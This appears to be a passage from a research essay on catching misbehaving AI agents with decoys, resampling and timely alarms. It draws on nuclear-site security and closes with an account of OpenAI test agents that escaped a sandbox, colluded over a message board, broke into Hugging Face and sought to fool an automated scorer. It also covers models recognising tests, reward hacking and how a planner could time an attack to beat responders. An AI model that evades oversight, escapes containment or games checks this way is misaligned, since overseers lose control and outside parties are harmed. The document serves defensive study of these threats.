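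It is also unclear what an AI would lose by being caught. A human clerk caught stealing faces prison and a ruined career, but an agent that expected the company to replace it next month might have nothing comparable to lose.

### When the adversary can suspect a test

An AI agent that finds an unguarded password may suspect that someone is testing it. It might then avoid the password, or behave well until it believes the test is over. It might also use the password because it thinks nothing in a test is real, in which case the alarm would be weaker evidence of what it would do in a situation it believed was real.

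In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a record came from an evaluation. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the twelve, so the strongest current models may do better.

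Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice on their own, because asking a model whether something is a test prompts it to consider the possibility. The limit also assumes that the models answered honestly. Earlier studies counted how often models raised the possibility without being asked. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Those figures could be too low, since a model may recognise a test without saying so.

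Even moderate skill at recognising decoys could be enough for a thief. Suppose that an agent could tell decoy accounts from real ones as well as the best of the twelve models told tests from real use, and that its levels of suspicion for the two kinds of account followed bell curves of equal width. If it was willing to avoid 5% of the real accounts, it would recognise about 54% of the decoys and be caught 23% of the time when it touched five accounts. If it was willing to avoid half of the real accounts, it would recognise about 96% of the decoys and be caught 4.5% of the time. A thief that needs only five accounts loses almost nothing by passing over 450 real ones, whereas a tester who has to map a whole network loses a lot by treating real machines as fakes. These percentages are only an illustration, because recognising a planted account is a different task from recognising a test.

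There is some evidence that models take decoys even when they recognise them. According to *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026), the security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models 174 made-up file listings, server logs and similar material, and asked which lines were worth attacking and which looked like traps. The models fell for the traps about 78% of the time, compared with 37% for people. When a model called something suspicious in its reasoning, it went ahead anyway in about 73% of cases. Horizon3.ai's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) reports that the study compared 10,962 decisions by models with the work of 47 human testers.

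This result is encouraging for defenders, but the models answered a single prompt, had no tools or memory, and faced no penalty for choosing a trap. A planner trying not to set off an alarm would have a reason to avoid suspected traps. The study also found that decoys distract people from real weaknesses nearby but hardly distract models, which can pursue both.

Studies disagree on whether warning AI attackers about decoys hinders them. hrbrmstr reports that the security company Tracebit repeated the Tularosa study with AI attackers and found that telling them decoys might be present sharply reduced their success, including that of Claude Opus 4.7. Horizon3.ai found no such benefit in its study and doesn't know whether the difference comes from the prompts, the decoys or the test environment. If Tracebit's result holds up, announcing decoys could protect a company from some AI attackers,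 though lower success alone doesn't show whether the models held back or tried and failed.

### Decoys that are reused or published

A decoy is less effective once attackers know its design. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI attack tool recognised publicly available honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% of the time otherwise. If the thief in the bookkeeping office became that much better at recognising decoys, the chance that at least one of its five touches sets off an alarm would fall from 35% to less than 2%.

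Models also learn from published text, so a decoy described in a paper or sold as a standard product may already be familiar to the next model. Researchers are already publishing decoys designed for AI attackers, such as the honeytokens that Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky propose in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* to lure and expose them. A company can use the general idea of such work, but it should probably make its own decoys and keep them out of anything it publishes. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues similarly expect decoys to become less effective if attackers learn which product a company uses, where it has placed the decoys and how it has set them up.

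If a company makes all 100 of its decoy accounts from one template, an agent that recognises the template can avoid every one of them. If the accounts are split evenly among 20 templates, recognising one template exposes only five. The response to an alarm can also reveal a decoy. For example, if an agent loses its login immediately after opening a particular account, other copies of the agent that can read the record of this can work out that the account was a decoy. The company should then replace that decoy and any others made from the same template.

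The company also needs a list of its decoys so staff don't pay them or delete them as errors. The bookkeeping agent can read most of the office's records, so the company has to keep the list somewhere the agent can't access.

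## Drawing the same step again and comparing the answers

Monitors and decoys respond to what an agent does, but a company can also use resampling to see what else the agent might have done in the same situation. The company has the bookkeeping agent propose a step several times before carrying it out, and the proposals can differ because a language model's output is partly random. The company can investigate when they do, or carry out the one that looks least suspicious. If four proposals pay a supplier's usual bank account and the fifth pays a new one, someone should find out why, even if the fifth would have looked ordinary alone.

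### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An agent's actions are also text, so chance can decide which action it takes. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated draws should be identical.

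Answers to the same prompt often differ, even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked one model 1,000 times at that setting to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. The server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how calculations are rounded. When the engineers removed this effect, all 1,000 answers were the same.

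Rounding differences reveal little about what else an agent might do, so a company that resamples needs to set the temperature above 0 and check that the setting works. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models repeatedly on the same questions. At a temperature of 0.7, one service at first returned the same series of actions in more than 99% of runs because it did not fully apply the setting. A company comparing draws from that service would have learned almost nothing about the agent's alternatives.

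### What five draws can reveal

Suppose that in a given situation, each draw has an independent 10% chance of being harmful and is otherwise honest. If five are drawn, all five are harmful with probability 0.1^5, or once in 100,000 cases, and all five are honest with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. In the other 41% of cases, the five include both harmful and honest draws.

If the company would normally carry out the first draw, the other four serve as a check on it. With k draws, each independently harmful with probability q, the chance that at least one of the others is harmless and so exposes a harmful first draw is 1 − q^(k − 1).

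| Chance that a draw is harmful (q) | All five are harmful | At least two differ | A harmful first draw is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 41% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 94% | 94% |
| 90% | 59% | 41% | 34% |
| 99% | 95% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column gives p, the chance of catching a step, which here depends mainly on the agent. If the agent would take the harmful action in every draw, p is zero whether there are five draws or fifty.

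Consistent behaviour is easier to find by ordinary testing. If the agent always steals in a certain situation, a company that reproduces the situation once will see the theft. If the agent steals in one draw out of ten, the company needs 22 tests for a 90% chance of seeing it, and it needs 230 if the agent steals in one out of a hundred. Resampling therefore works best against erratic behaviour that a short series of tests would miss. The tests still have to include the right situation, and the agent must not recognise them as tests. In AI control studies of tasks with many steps, the value of resampling depended heavily on the attacker's strategy.

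If the company carries out the least suspicious proposal, it doesn't have to investigate every disagreement, but it relies on the monitor's ranking. In the earlier example, the average suspicion score was 0 for honest actions and 0.5 for disguised steps. If one draw in ten is harmful, picking the lowest score out of five lowers the share of harmful actions only from 10% to 5.5%. If the harmful steps were undisguised and averaged 3, the share would fall to about 0.03%. Comparing the proposals with each other depends less on the monitor's ability to recognize harm, since it is easier to notice that two payments go to different accounts than to tell which account is fraudulent.

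### When the draws agree for a bad reason

The 0.001% figure holds only if each draw independently has a 10% chance of being harmful. An agent that steals in every draw in one situation out of ten, and never steals in the other nine, is also harmful in 10% of draws overall. But its five draws in any one situation never differ, so all five are harmful in 10% of cases. A company therefore can't predict how well resampling will work from an average over many situations.

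Mehta's condition is that the runs are independent given the task. Each run used a fresh random seed, and the tools kept nothing from earlier runs. If earlier runs had changed a database that later runs used, the condition would have failed. To meet the same condition, the bookkeeping office would have to generate each of the five proposals without access to the others, and collect all five before carrying out any of them.

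All the draws start from the same history. If the agent's notes say to pay the fake supplier on Friday, every draw that day will be based on those notes. An honest agent would probably pay too, since by then the supplier is approved and its invoice is due. So resampling is most useful where a theft first departs from honest work, such as when the agent registers a supplier or changes bank details, while most other checks work better close to the harm.

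Ordinary mistakes show a similar pattern. Mehta ran each model ten times on each of 200 questions that required several searches, and the models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early mistake often committed the agent to a wrong answer and other runs repeated it. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models. Their accuracy rose from 74–82% to about 88%, but they answered only 54–62% of the questions. The fourth model barely improved.

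Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in every draw. They counted an error as self-consistent if 16 answers to the same question all had the same wrong meaning. A method that compares draws got scores between 0.36 and 0.54 at telling self-consistent errors from correct answers, where guessing scores 0.5. This result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected errors on which the draws agreed. The more important finding is that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between draws, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more.

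### Harmless differences

The opposite problem is that honest draws also differ. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 office-style tasks, such as scheduling meetings and searching email, ten times each. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools the agents used scored 0.87, and the inputs they gave those tools scored 0.69. The final written answers were identical less than 5% of the time.

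Agents failed more often when their choice of tools varied. They completed 90% of tasks correctly where that choice was most consistent and 61% where it was least consistent. Differences in the details didn't predict failure, since many were trivial, such as "Alice" versus "alice". The tests used older models and simulated tools, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents.

A legitimate payment and a fraudulent one can use the same tool and differ only in the account number. The company therefore has to compare both the tools and the details that decide where money goes, such as the payee, account and amount, and ignore the wording of the memo. It should also give the agent specific tasks, because in Yagubyan's study the score for details fell from 0.72 to 0.52 when the request was ambiguous.

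Even a little harmless variation produces many false alarms. Suppose each honest draw has a 1% chance of containing an oddity that the comparison treats as a difference in kind. Five draws then raise a false alarm 4.9% of the time, or about 12,000 times a year if the company resamples all 250,000 of the agent's actions. If it resamples only the 5,000 supplier registrations and changes of bank details, it gets about 245 false alarms a year.

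### Computers that vote

Engineers compared the outputs of duplicate machines long before language models existed. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) analyses computers in which three identical modules do the same work and a circuit passes on the majority's output. If each module works with probability R and the modules fail independently, the majority is right with probability 3R² − 2R³. At R = 0.9, this is 97%. At R = 0.5, the majority is no more reliable than a single module, and at R = 0.4 it is right only 35% of the time.

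Majority votes among draws have the same weakness. If 10% of draws are harmful, the majority of five draws is harmful about 0.9% of the time. If 60% are harmful, the majority is harmful 68% of the time, so the vote makes theft more likely than a single draw would. Acting only when all five draws agree would lower the 68% to 7.8%.

Lyons and Vanderkulk also showed that reliability depends on where the votes take place. If a computer has a 37% chance of running without failure for as long as its users need it, tripling the whole machine and voting on its final output would lower that chance to 31%. Dividing it into 60 modules, tripling each and voting after every one would raise the chance to 95%, provided the voting circuits never fail. Mehta voted on the final answers of complete runs. Voting at each step might have corrected more of the early mistakes, though Mehta did not test this.

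Three identical computers help against a worn-out part, which usually fails in only one of them, but not against an attack on a flaw in their software, which all three share.

### Versions that an attack cannot satisfy at once

Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *N-Variant Systems*, dealt with this by using software to generate copies with known differences that matter to an attacker. This method did not rely on programmers happening to make different mistakes. John Knight, one of the group, had shown in an earlier experiment with Leveson that separately written programs share faults.

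In one design, two versions of a web server receive every request. They handle normal requests identically but have no valid memory addresses in common. An attack that relies on a fixed address can therefore work in only one version. The other crashes, and the system stops both before any output leaves.

The guarantee depends on two conditions:

1. The versions stay equivalent as long as they receive normal input.
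2. Any input that compromises one version makes another fail in a way that the system can detect.

If both hold, the attacker can know everything about the design and still fail. But the guarantee covers only attacks that depend on the built-in difference, so it doesn't cover an attack that needs no fixed address. Later work extended the method but kept this limit. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, used it against a class of attacks that corrupt data, and *dMVX* (2020) notes that a system's exact guarantees depend on which differences its designers give each version.

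Neither condition holds for draws from a single model. Honest draws vary, so they aren't equivalent on normal input. And an action that is possible in one draw is generally possible in the others, because they all come from the same model in the same situation. Five draws are more like five identical computers than five N-variant versions. Comparing them exposes a lapse that occurs in only some draws, but isn't guaranteed to catch a plan that the model would follow every time.

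The procedure does carry over. The company should compare all the draws before any of them takes effect, and it should give every draw the same information. Cox and colleagues learned the need for identical information from their first prototype, which ran the versions on separate machines. A web page that showed the time or the machine's address could differ between versions and cause a false alarm. Their second prototype ran both versions on one machine and gave them the same answers from the operating system.

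Taking some of the draws from another developer's model would come closer to an N-variant system. Tan and colleagues found that when one model made self-consistent errors, a model from another developer consistently repeated the same errors on only 9.6% of those questions. Different models can still share mistakes, as the studies of correlated errors found, and there is no guarantee that one model would reject a harmful action that the other accepts.

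### What the extra draws cost

Five draws take about five times as much computation as one. Mehta's three runs per question tripled the cost, to between 3 and 15 cents. The time taken can increase by much less, because the draws can run at the same time and the company carries out only one action. Resampling every action in the bookkeeping office would take a million extra draws a year, but resampling only the 5,000 registrations and changes of bank details would take 20,000.

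Because the agent has to avoid disagreement at every step, a longer attack makes each draw more valuable, but only if the agent's behaviour keeps varying. The table shows the chance that an attack goes through without any disagreement, with five draws at each step.

| How often draws are harmful | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, independently at every step | 59% | 7% | 0.003% |
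| 90% at the first step, 100% afterwards | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 100% at every step | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first for an agent that writes down its plan and then follows it. Yagubyan found that 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, which also suggests that later steps add less. If each step varies a little, the company can add up the evidence over many steps, as it can with suspicion scores, but it gets no evidence this way if the plan never varies.

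## Whether the alarm comes in time to stop the attack

The fourth premise is that the alarm comes early enough to stop the attack and that someone acts on it. A company that compares five proposed payments before making any of them can take as long as it likes to decide. It has less time with most monitors and decoys, because they raise an alarm while the agent keeps working. Engineers who protect nuclear sites have worked on this problem since the 1970s and treat it as a race between the intruder and the guards.

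### Detection, delay and response

A nuclear site has sensors to detect an intruder, barriers to delay the intruder, and guards to respond. The guards start responding at the first alarm, so a wall that takes ten minutes to get through gives them ten extra minutes if the sensor is in front of it and none if the sensor is behind it.

Bennett (1977), who worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, presented a method in *EASI* called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. It was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. For a given route, it calculates the probability of interruption, which Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines as the chance that the guards arrive before the intruders complete their task. The critical detection point is the last point on the route where the intruders' remaining steps take at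 least as long as the guards' response, so an alarm there still comes in time.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's theft has the five steps in the table, and the money can't be recovered once the last step ends. A check catches each step at its start with probability 0.3, and the company needs 30 minutes after an alarm to stop the agent.

| Step | Time it takes | Time left when it starts | Does an alarm come in time? |
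| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Register a false supplier | 60 minutes | 135 minutes | Yes |
| 2. Get the supplier approved | 40 minutes | 75 minutes | Yes |
| 3. Submit an invoice | 20 minutes | 35 minutes | Yes |
| 4. Get the invoice approved | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | No |
| 5. Release the payment | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | No |

The critical detection point is the start of the third step. Only the first three alarms can help, so the company interrupts the theft with probability 1 − 0.7^3, or 66%. Counting all five alarms would give 83%, but that includes the roughly 17% of attempts in which the first alarm comes too late.

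A planner that knows the response time has good reason to be careful up to the critical detection point and quick afterwards. If it makes the first three steps look ordinary, so that the checks catch each with probability 0.05, the company interrupts only 14% of attempts. The company would still notice 58% of attempts, but mostly too late to stop them.

The order of the steps therefore matters as much as their number. If the same five steps ran from shortest to longest, all five alarms would come in time, and the chance of interrupting the theft would be 83%. Adding ten one-minute steps to the end of the original sequence, each with its own check, would raise the chance of noticing the theft to 99.5%. The chance of interrupting it would stay at 66%, because only 25 minutes would remain when the fourth step started.

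Time also changes which route is best for the planner. In the earlier example, the two-step theft using changed bank details succeeded 36% of the time. If both steps together take less than 30 minutes and the checks only raise alarms, it succeeds every time.

Security engineers use an adversary sequence diagram to compare routes into a site. The diagram shows the site's areas from the outside in, with the fences, doors and walls between them. Each barrier has a detection probability and a delay, and a route crosses one barrier at each layer. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, a training program, finds the route with the lowest probability of interruption.

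### When the times are uncertain

In the example, the third alarm comes with just five minutes to spare. If the response took 40 minutes instead of 30, that alarm would be useless and the chance of interruption would fall to 51%. Real response times vary, so EASI works out how likely each alarm is to be early enough:

P(interruption) = sum over all steps of P(first alarm comes at this step) × P(guards then arrive in time).

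*Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise, models the sabotage of an imaginary reactor site. The intruder needs 320 seconds to complete the attack, and the guards need 146 seconds to respond. At the critical detection point, the last point where an alarm would give the guards enough time, the intruder has 164 seconds left, so the guards have 18 seconds to spare. If every time were exact, the site would have a 78% chance of interrupting the attack. But the guards' response time has a standard deviation of 44 seconds and the intruder's pace also varies, so the guards would arrive in time after an alarm at that point only about 64% of the time. The overall chance of interrupting the attack, calculated with the EASI model, is 54%.

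The exercise then improves the site one change at a time.

| Change, added to those above it | Time left at the critical detection point | Chance of interruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (guards take 146 seconds) | 164 seconds | 54% |
| Guards take 90 seconds | 104 seconds | 88% |
| Two more minutes of delay at the target | 165 seconds | 99% |
| Another sensor on the inner fence | 165 seconds | 99% |

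The faster guards and the extra delay help because they move the critical detection point later, so sensors that used to detect intruders too late now detect them in time. When the exercise then adds another sensor, the existing ones already catch nearly every intruder early enough.

Analysts traditionally estimate delay by adding up the times for each task. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson object that this method barely accounts for uncertainty, complexity or the efficiency intruders lose when they do one task after another. Tired intruders would take longer than the estimate, giving the guards more time, but an AI agent probably wouldn't slow down in the same way.

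The response must also succeed once it arrives. *Path Analysis* defines the whole system's effectiveness as the chance of interruption multiplied by the chance of neutralization, which is the chance that the guards defeat the intruder once they arrive. If the company interrupts 66% of thefts but the person who responds makes the right decision only 80% of the time, it stops 53% of thefts. Gordon and Wyss (2005) used the same probabilities to compare methods for assessing sites whose physical security depends on computers.

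### Delays, approvals and reversible actions

A company can often create delay more cheaply than a nuclear site can, by holding a payment. If the final payment were held for 30 minutes, any of the five alarms would come early enough to stop it. The chance of interrupting the planner that disguises its first three steps would rise from 14% to 58%. The same hold before the supplier's registration would not help, because no check could have raised an alarm by then.

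Unlike an alarm, a required approval holds the payment until someone agrees to it, so the money stays if nobody responds. Suppose a person must approve the final payment, replacing the alarm on that step, and catches the disguised theft with probability 0.3. The chance of stopping the theft rises from 14% to 40%. If that person must also resolve any open alarms before approving, an alarm at the fourth step can also stop the theft, and the chance rises to 58%.

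If an attack's last step can be reversed, an alarm after that step can still come in time. For example, if a bank can recall a payment for a day, a check of the ledger that evening is early enough. *Path Analysis* makes a similar distinction between sabotage and theft. The saboteur has finished once the explosives are set, but a thief who has taken the fuel still needs 140 seconds to leave the site.

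If a company keeps backups, it can restore a file that an agent deleted, even if the alarm comes after the deletion. But it can't recall a customer list that has reached a stranger's computer, so it has to hold outgoing data or require approval before the data leaves the company.

### The Y-12 intrusion

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE) and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the wall of the uranium storage building. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and hit it with a hammer. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes what happened at each layer of security.

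| Layer | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Sensors around the building | Raised several alarms, which guards knew about immediately |
| Fixed camera covering the point of entry | Had not worked for about six months |
| Movable camera | Showed the trespassers, but the officer operating it did not notice them |
| Local alarm | An officer silenced it without looking outside |
| Noise of the hammer | Officers assumed that maintenance workers were making it |
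| First officer to arrive | Noticed the trespassers only when they walked up to surrender |

According to Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, a federal official wrote that the intruders had set off many alarms in a "multi-layered sensor system" but that the guard force failed to react. A review two months earlier had found that the site was very likely to detect intruders, but the DOE Office of Inspector General noted that it had covered only the alarm system.

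The guards at Y-12 had learned to expect false alarms. Representative Loretta Sanchez said there were hundreds a day, according to the House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013). Oak Ridge Today reported that animals caused many of them, and that this might have "numbed" the guards. Adding up the alarms along the fences would probably have helped, but the guards seem to have dismissed them one by one.

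The officers also had an innocent explanation for the hammering, telling the inquiry that maintenance workers often turned up at night without warning. The office that supervised such work replied that it had a process for informing the guards, and the inquiry could not reconcile the two accounts.

Broken equipment slowed the response. When a camera failed, managers relied on sending an officer to look and delayed repairs. A senior security official told the inquiry that this habit and the false alarms may have made the guards complacent. Routine tests missed the full extent of the problem because they checked only whether a device was sending a signal. One device had a broken feature that, if working, would probably have detected the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone.

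Y-12's builders had also left out a barrier that other sites used to delay intruders. Some officials attributed this to the budget, and another defended it because the building itself was strong. After being told in December 2011 to plan for less money, the security contractor ended nightly interior patrols and reduced roving ones. Y-12 had been improving its sensors, and headquarters officials cited the new technology as part of the justification for these cuts, which left fewer people to respond to alarms.

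The first officer was slow to leave for the scene and arrived about 20 minutes after the activists reached the building, according to POGO, a watchdog group. The officer then took a phone call in the patrol car, and later let the activists walk around and take things out of their bags. Nobody secured the scene until a supervisor came, and a lieutenant ordered a lockdown only after that. EASI would have counted the first officer's arrival as an interruption, although the officer did not neutralize the activists. They did not get into the building, and nobody knows whether they would have had time to if they had brought the means to break in.

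Y-12 repaired its cameras, increased patrols and added barriers around the building. *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013) reports that the site also cleared the backlog of critical repairs, set a 24-hour standard for new ones and added staff in the central alarm station. Separate contractors had been responsible for the guards and the alarms, and one of them took over both.

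The false alarms were harder to fix. Y-12 kept many of its old sensors while installing a more sensitive alarm system, and the combination raised the number of false and nuisance alarms by nearly 25%. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), these made up more than 35% of the alarms operators handled between May 2012 and July 2014. Operators said the distraction still made them less efficient.

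### Agents that work in seconds

The activists walked and cut fences at human speed, but the bookkeeping agent could probably complete its five steps in seconds if no person had to act. The next table compares the original theft with one in which the steps take 60, 40, 20, 10 and 5 seconds. The checks again catch each step with probability 0.3.

| Time from alarm to stopping the agent | Stopped if the theft takes 135 minutes | Stopped if it takes 135 seconds |
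| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 minutes | 51% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 66% | 0% |
| 1 minute | 83% | 51% |
| None, because the check blocks the step | 83% | 83% |

Some attacks by AI agents take many hours. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to get through AISI's hardest simulated network, so an alarm in the first 14 hours would usually have left at least an hour to respond. An agent that already has the permissions it needs may be able to skip this long stage. But it still can't speed up a person who approves suppliers or a bank that processes payments overnight, so these steps are good places for a company to keep some delay.

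Faint evidence is less useful against a fast attack. In the earlier example, the cumulative sum raised an alarm after about 29 disguised steps, so it would usually be too late for a 20-step attack, even if the company could stop the agent instantly.

### Alert targets in 2026

OpenAI published targets for its internal monitoring in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that this monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that works in stages:

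1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine its actions and any available reasoning.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

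If both stages take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes between the first sign of trouble and the decision to pause. The agent can also act before the system flags anything, and a pause may take time to carry out. The targets are still stricter than OpenAI's earlier practice for internal coding agents. According to AiNews, a model rated each session within 30 minutes after it ended. Such an alarm can stop an attack that continues into another session, but not one that has already finished.

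OpenAI did not publish how often it meets these targets. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity, so even a slow alarm takes substantial computing power.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, used in the company's riskiest tests, that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Previously, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. For most other internal work by agents, Anthropic expanded monitoring that happens after the agent has acted, so those alarms may still come too late to stop a fast attack.

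### Who can stop the work

An alert at 2 a.m. is of little use if the only person who may suspend the agent is asleep. The company should therefore measure separately how long a check takes to raise an alarm and how long the alarm takes to reach someone who can and will stop the agent. Halving a one-minute detection time makes almost no difference if the alarm then takes eight hours to reach that person. An agent that plans its attack would also choose the hour when the response is slowest, so the weekday average is the wrong figure to use.

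OpenAI's rule is useful because it decides in advance that teams who are unsure must pause unless they can show that the alarm is false. At Y-12, guards who were unsure assumed that nothing was wrong. But the rule as OpenAI describes it lets the agent keep working while people investigate. A company could instead have software pause the agent immediately and require a person to restart it.

Automatic pauses are practical if they are short and rare. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the bookkeeping office would have 250 unnecessary pauses a year, about one every working day. If each lasted 30 minutes, the agent would lose 125 hours a year. That would be acceptable for processing most invoices, but probably not for running a hospital's ventilation.

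OpenAI also uses automatic stops for customers. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop potentially unauthorized activity. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues, while elsewhere the task ends. The user can respond quickly, but may be impatient for the result and know less than a security team about what to look for. OpenAI's developer documentation says that for some kinds of request the system can send an alert without stopping the conversation. The documentation also recommends human approval for consequential actions.

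The person with authority also has to take the alarm seriously. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use too long. Those warnings were about faulty training tasks, not attacks, but a reviewer who has seen many false alarms could dismiss a correct warning about either.

A company can measure its response time by staging a harmful action and timing how long staff take to stop the agent, including at night and at weekends. The timing is realistic only if staff don't know about the drill beforehand. In 2004, the US Department of Energy's Inspector General found that two guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant had seen computer simulations of the scenarios before a performance test, so the results may have made the guard force look better prepared than it was.

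## How the alarms worked in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking other systems without authorization. People at OpenAI had been seeing warning signs for six weeks. The incident tests all four premises more realistically than a drill would, because the people who received the alarms did not know what was coming.

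The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release.

OpenAI published its account on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. OpenAI chose the dates the three could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that the report marks every removal important to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded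 how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, so the timeline of alarms comes from OpenAI alone.

### Warnings and decisions

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action at the time |
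| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A shared service had crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' logins and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
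| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on internal accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked all new ExploitGym runs |

On 27 June, the responders established that agents in the test were using the shared service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff let the run continue, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that people expect agents in a hacking test to do things that look like hacking, much as the guards at Y-12 expected maintenance workers to make noise.

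The response on 5 July was stronger, but it concentrated on the damaged service. Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response didn't know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant, even though colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. They allowed the tests to restart after fixing the weaknesses they knew about. Closing one way out delayed the agents very little. They found another and were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest run in METR's records began.

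Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely agrees. Its technical report says some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says those signals should have led to one.

### Rewards for single steps

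The agents had practised some of the necessary steps during training. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, which makes them more likely to repeat whatever they did. OpenAI reviewed this training after the incident and found cases in which a model had earned the reward by going outside the limits of its task.

In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the page had no way to set it, so the agent took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time that way. In another, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original and copied it.

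Each agent received an immediate reward for a step that an attack might also need, though neither was attacking another company. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one training run. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI says that the training may have contributed to what happened in July, but it hasn't shown that the agents would have behaved differently without that training.

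An attack that takes many steps is hard to find by blind search, but rewarding the steps one at a time removes that protection. The model could learn each step separately, long before any task required all of them, just as HIV can evolve resistance to each drug in turn when the drugs are given one after another.

The agents needed foresight to join the steps into a route, though they seem to have planned as they went. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents could already work out the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got each answer, so they looked for ways to fool it.

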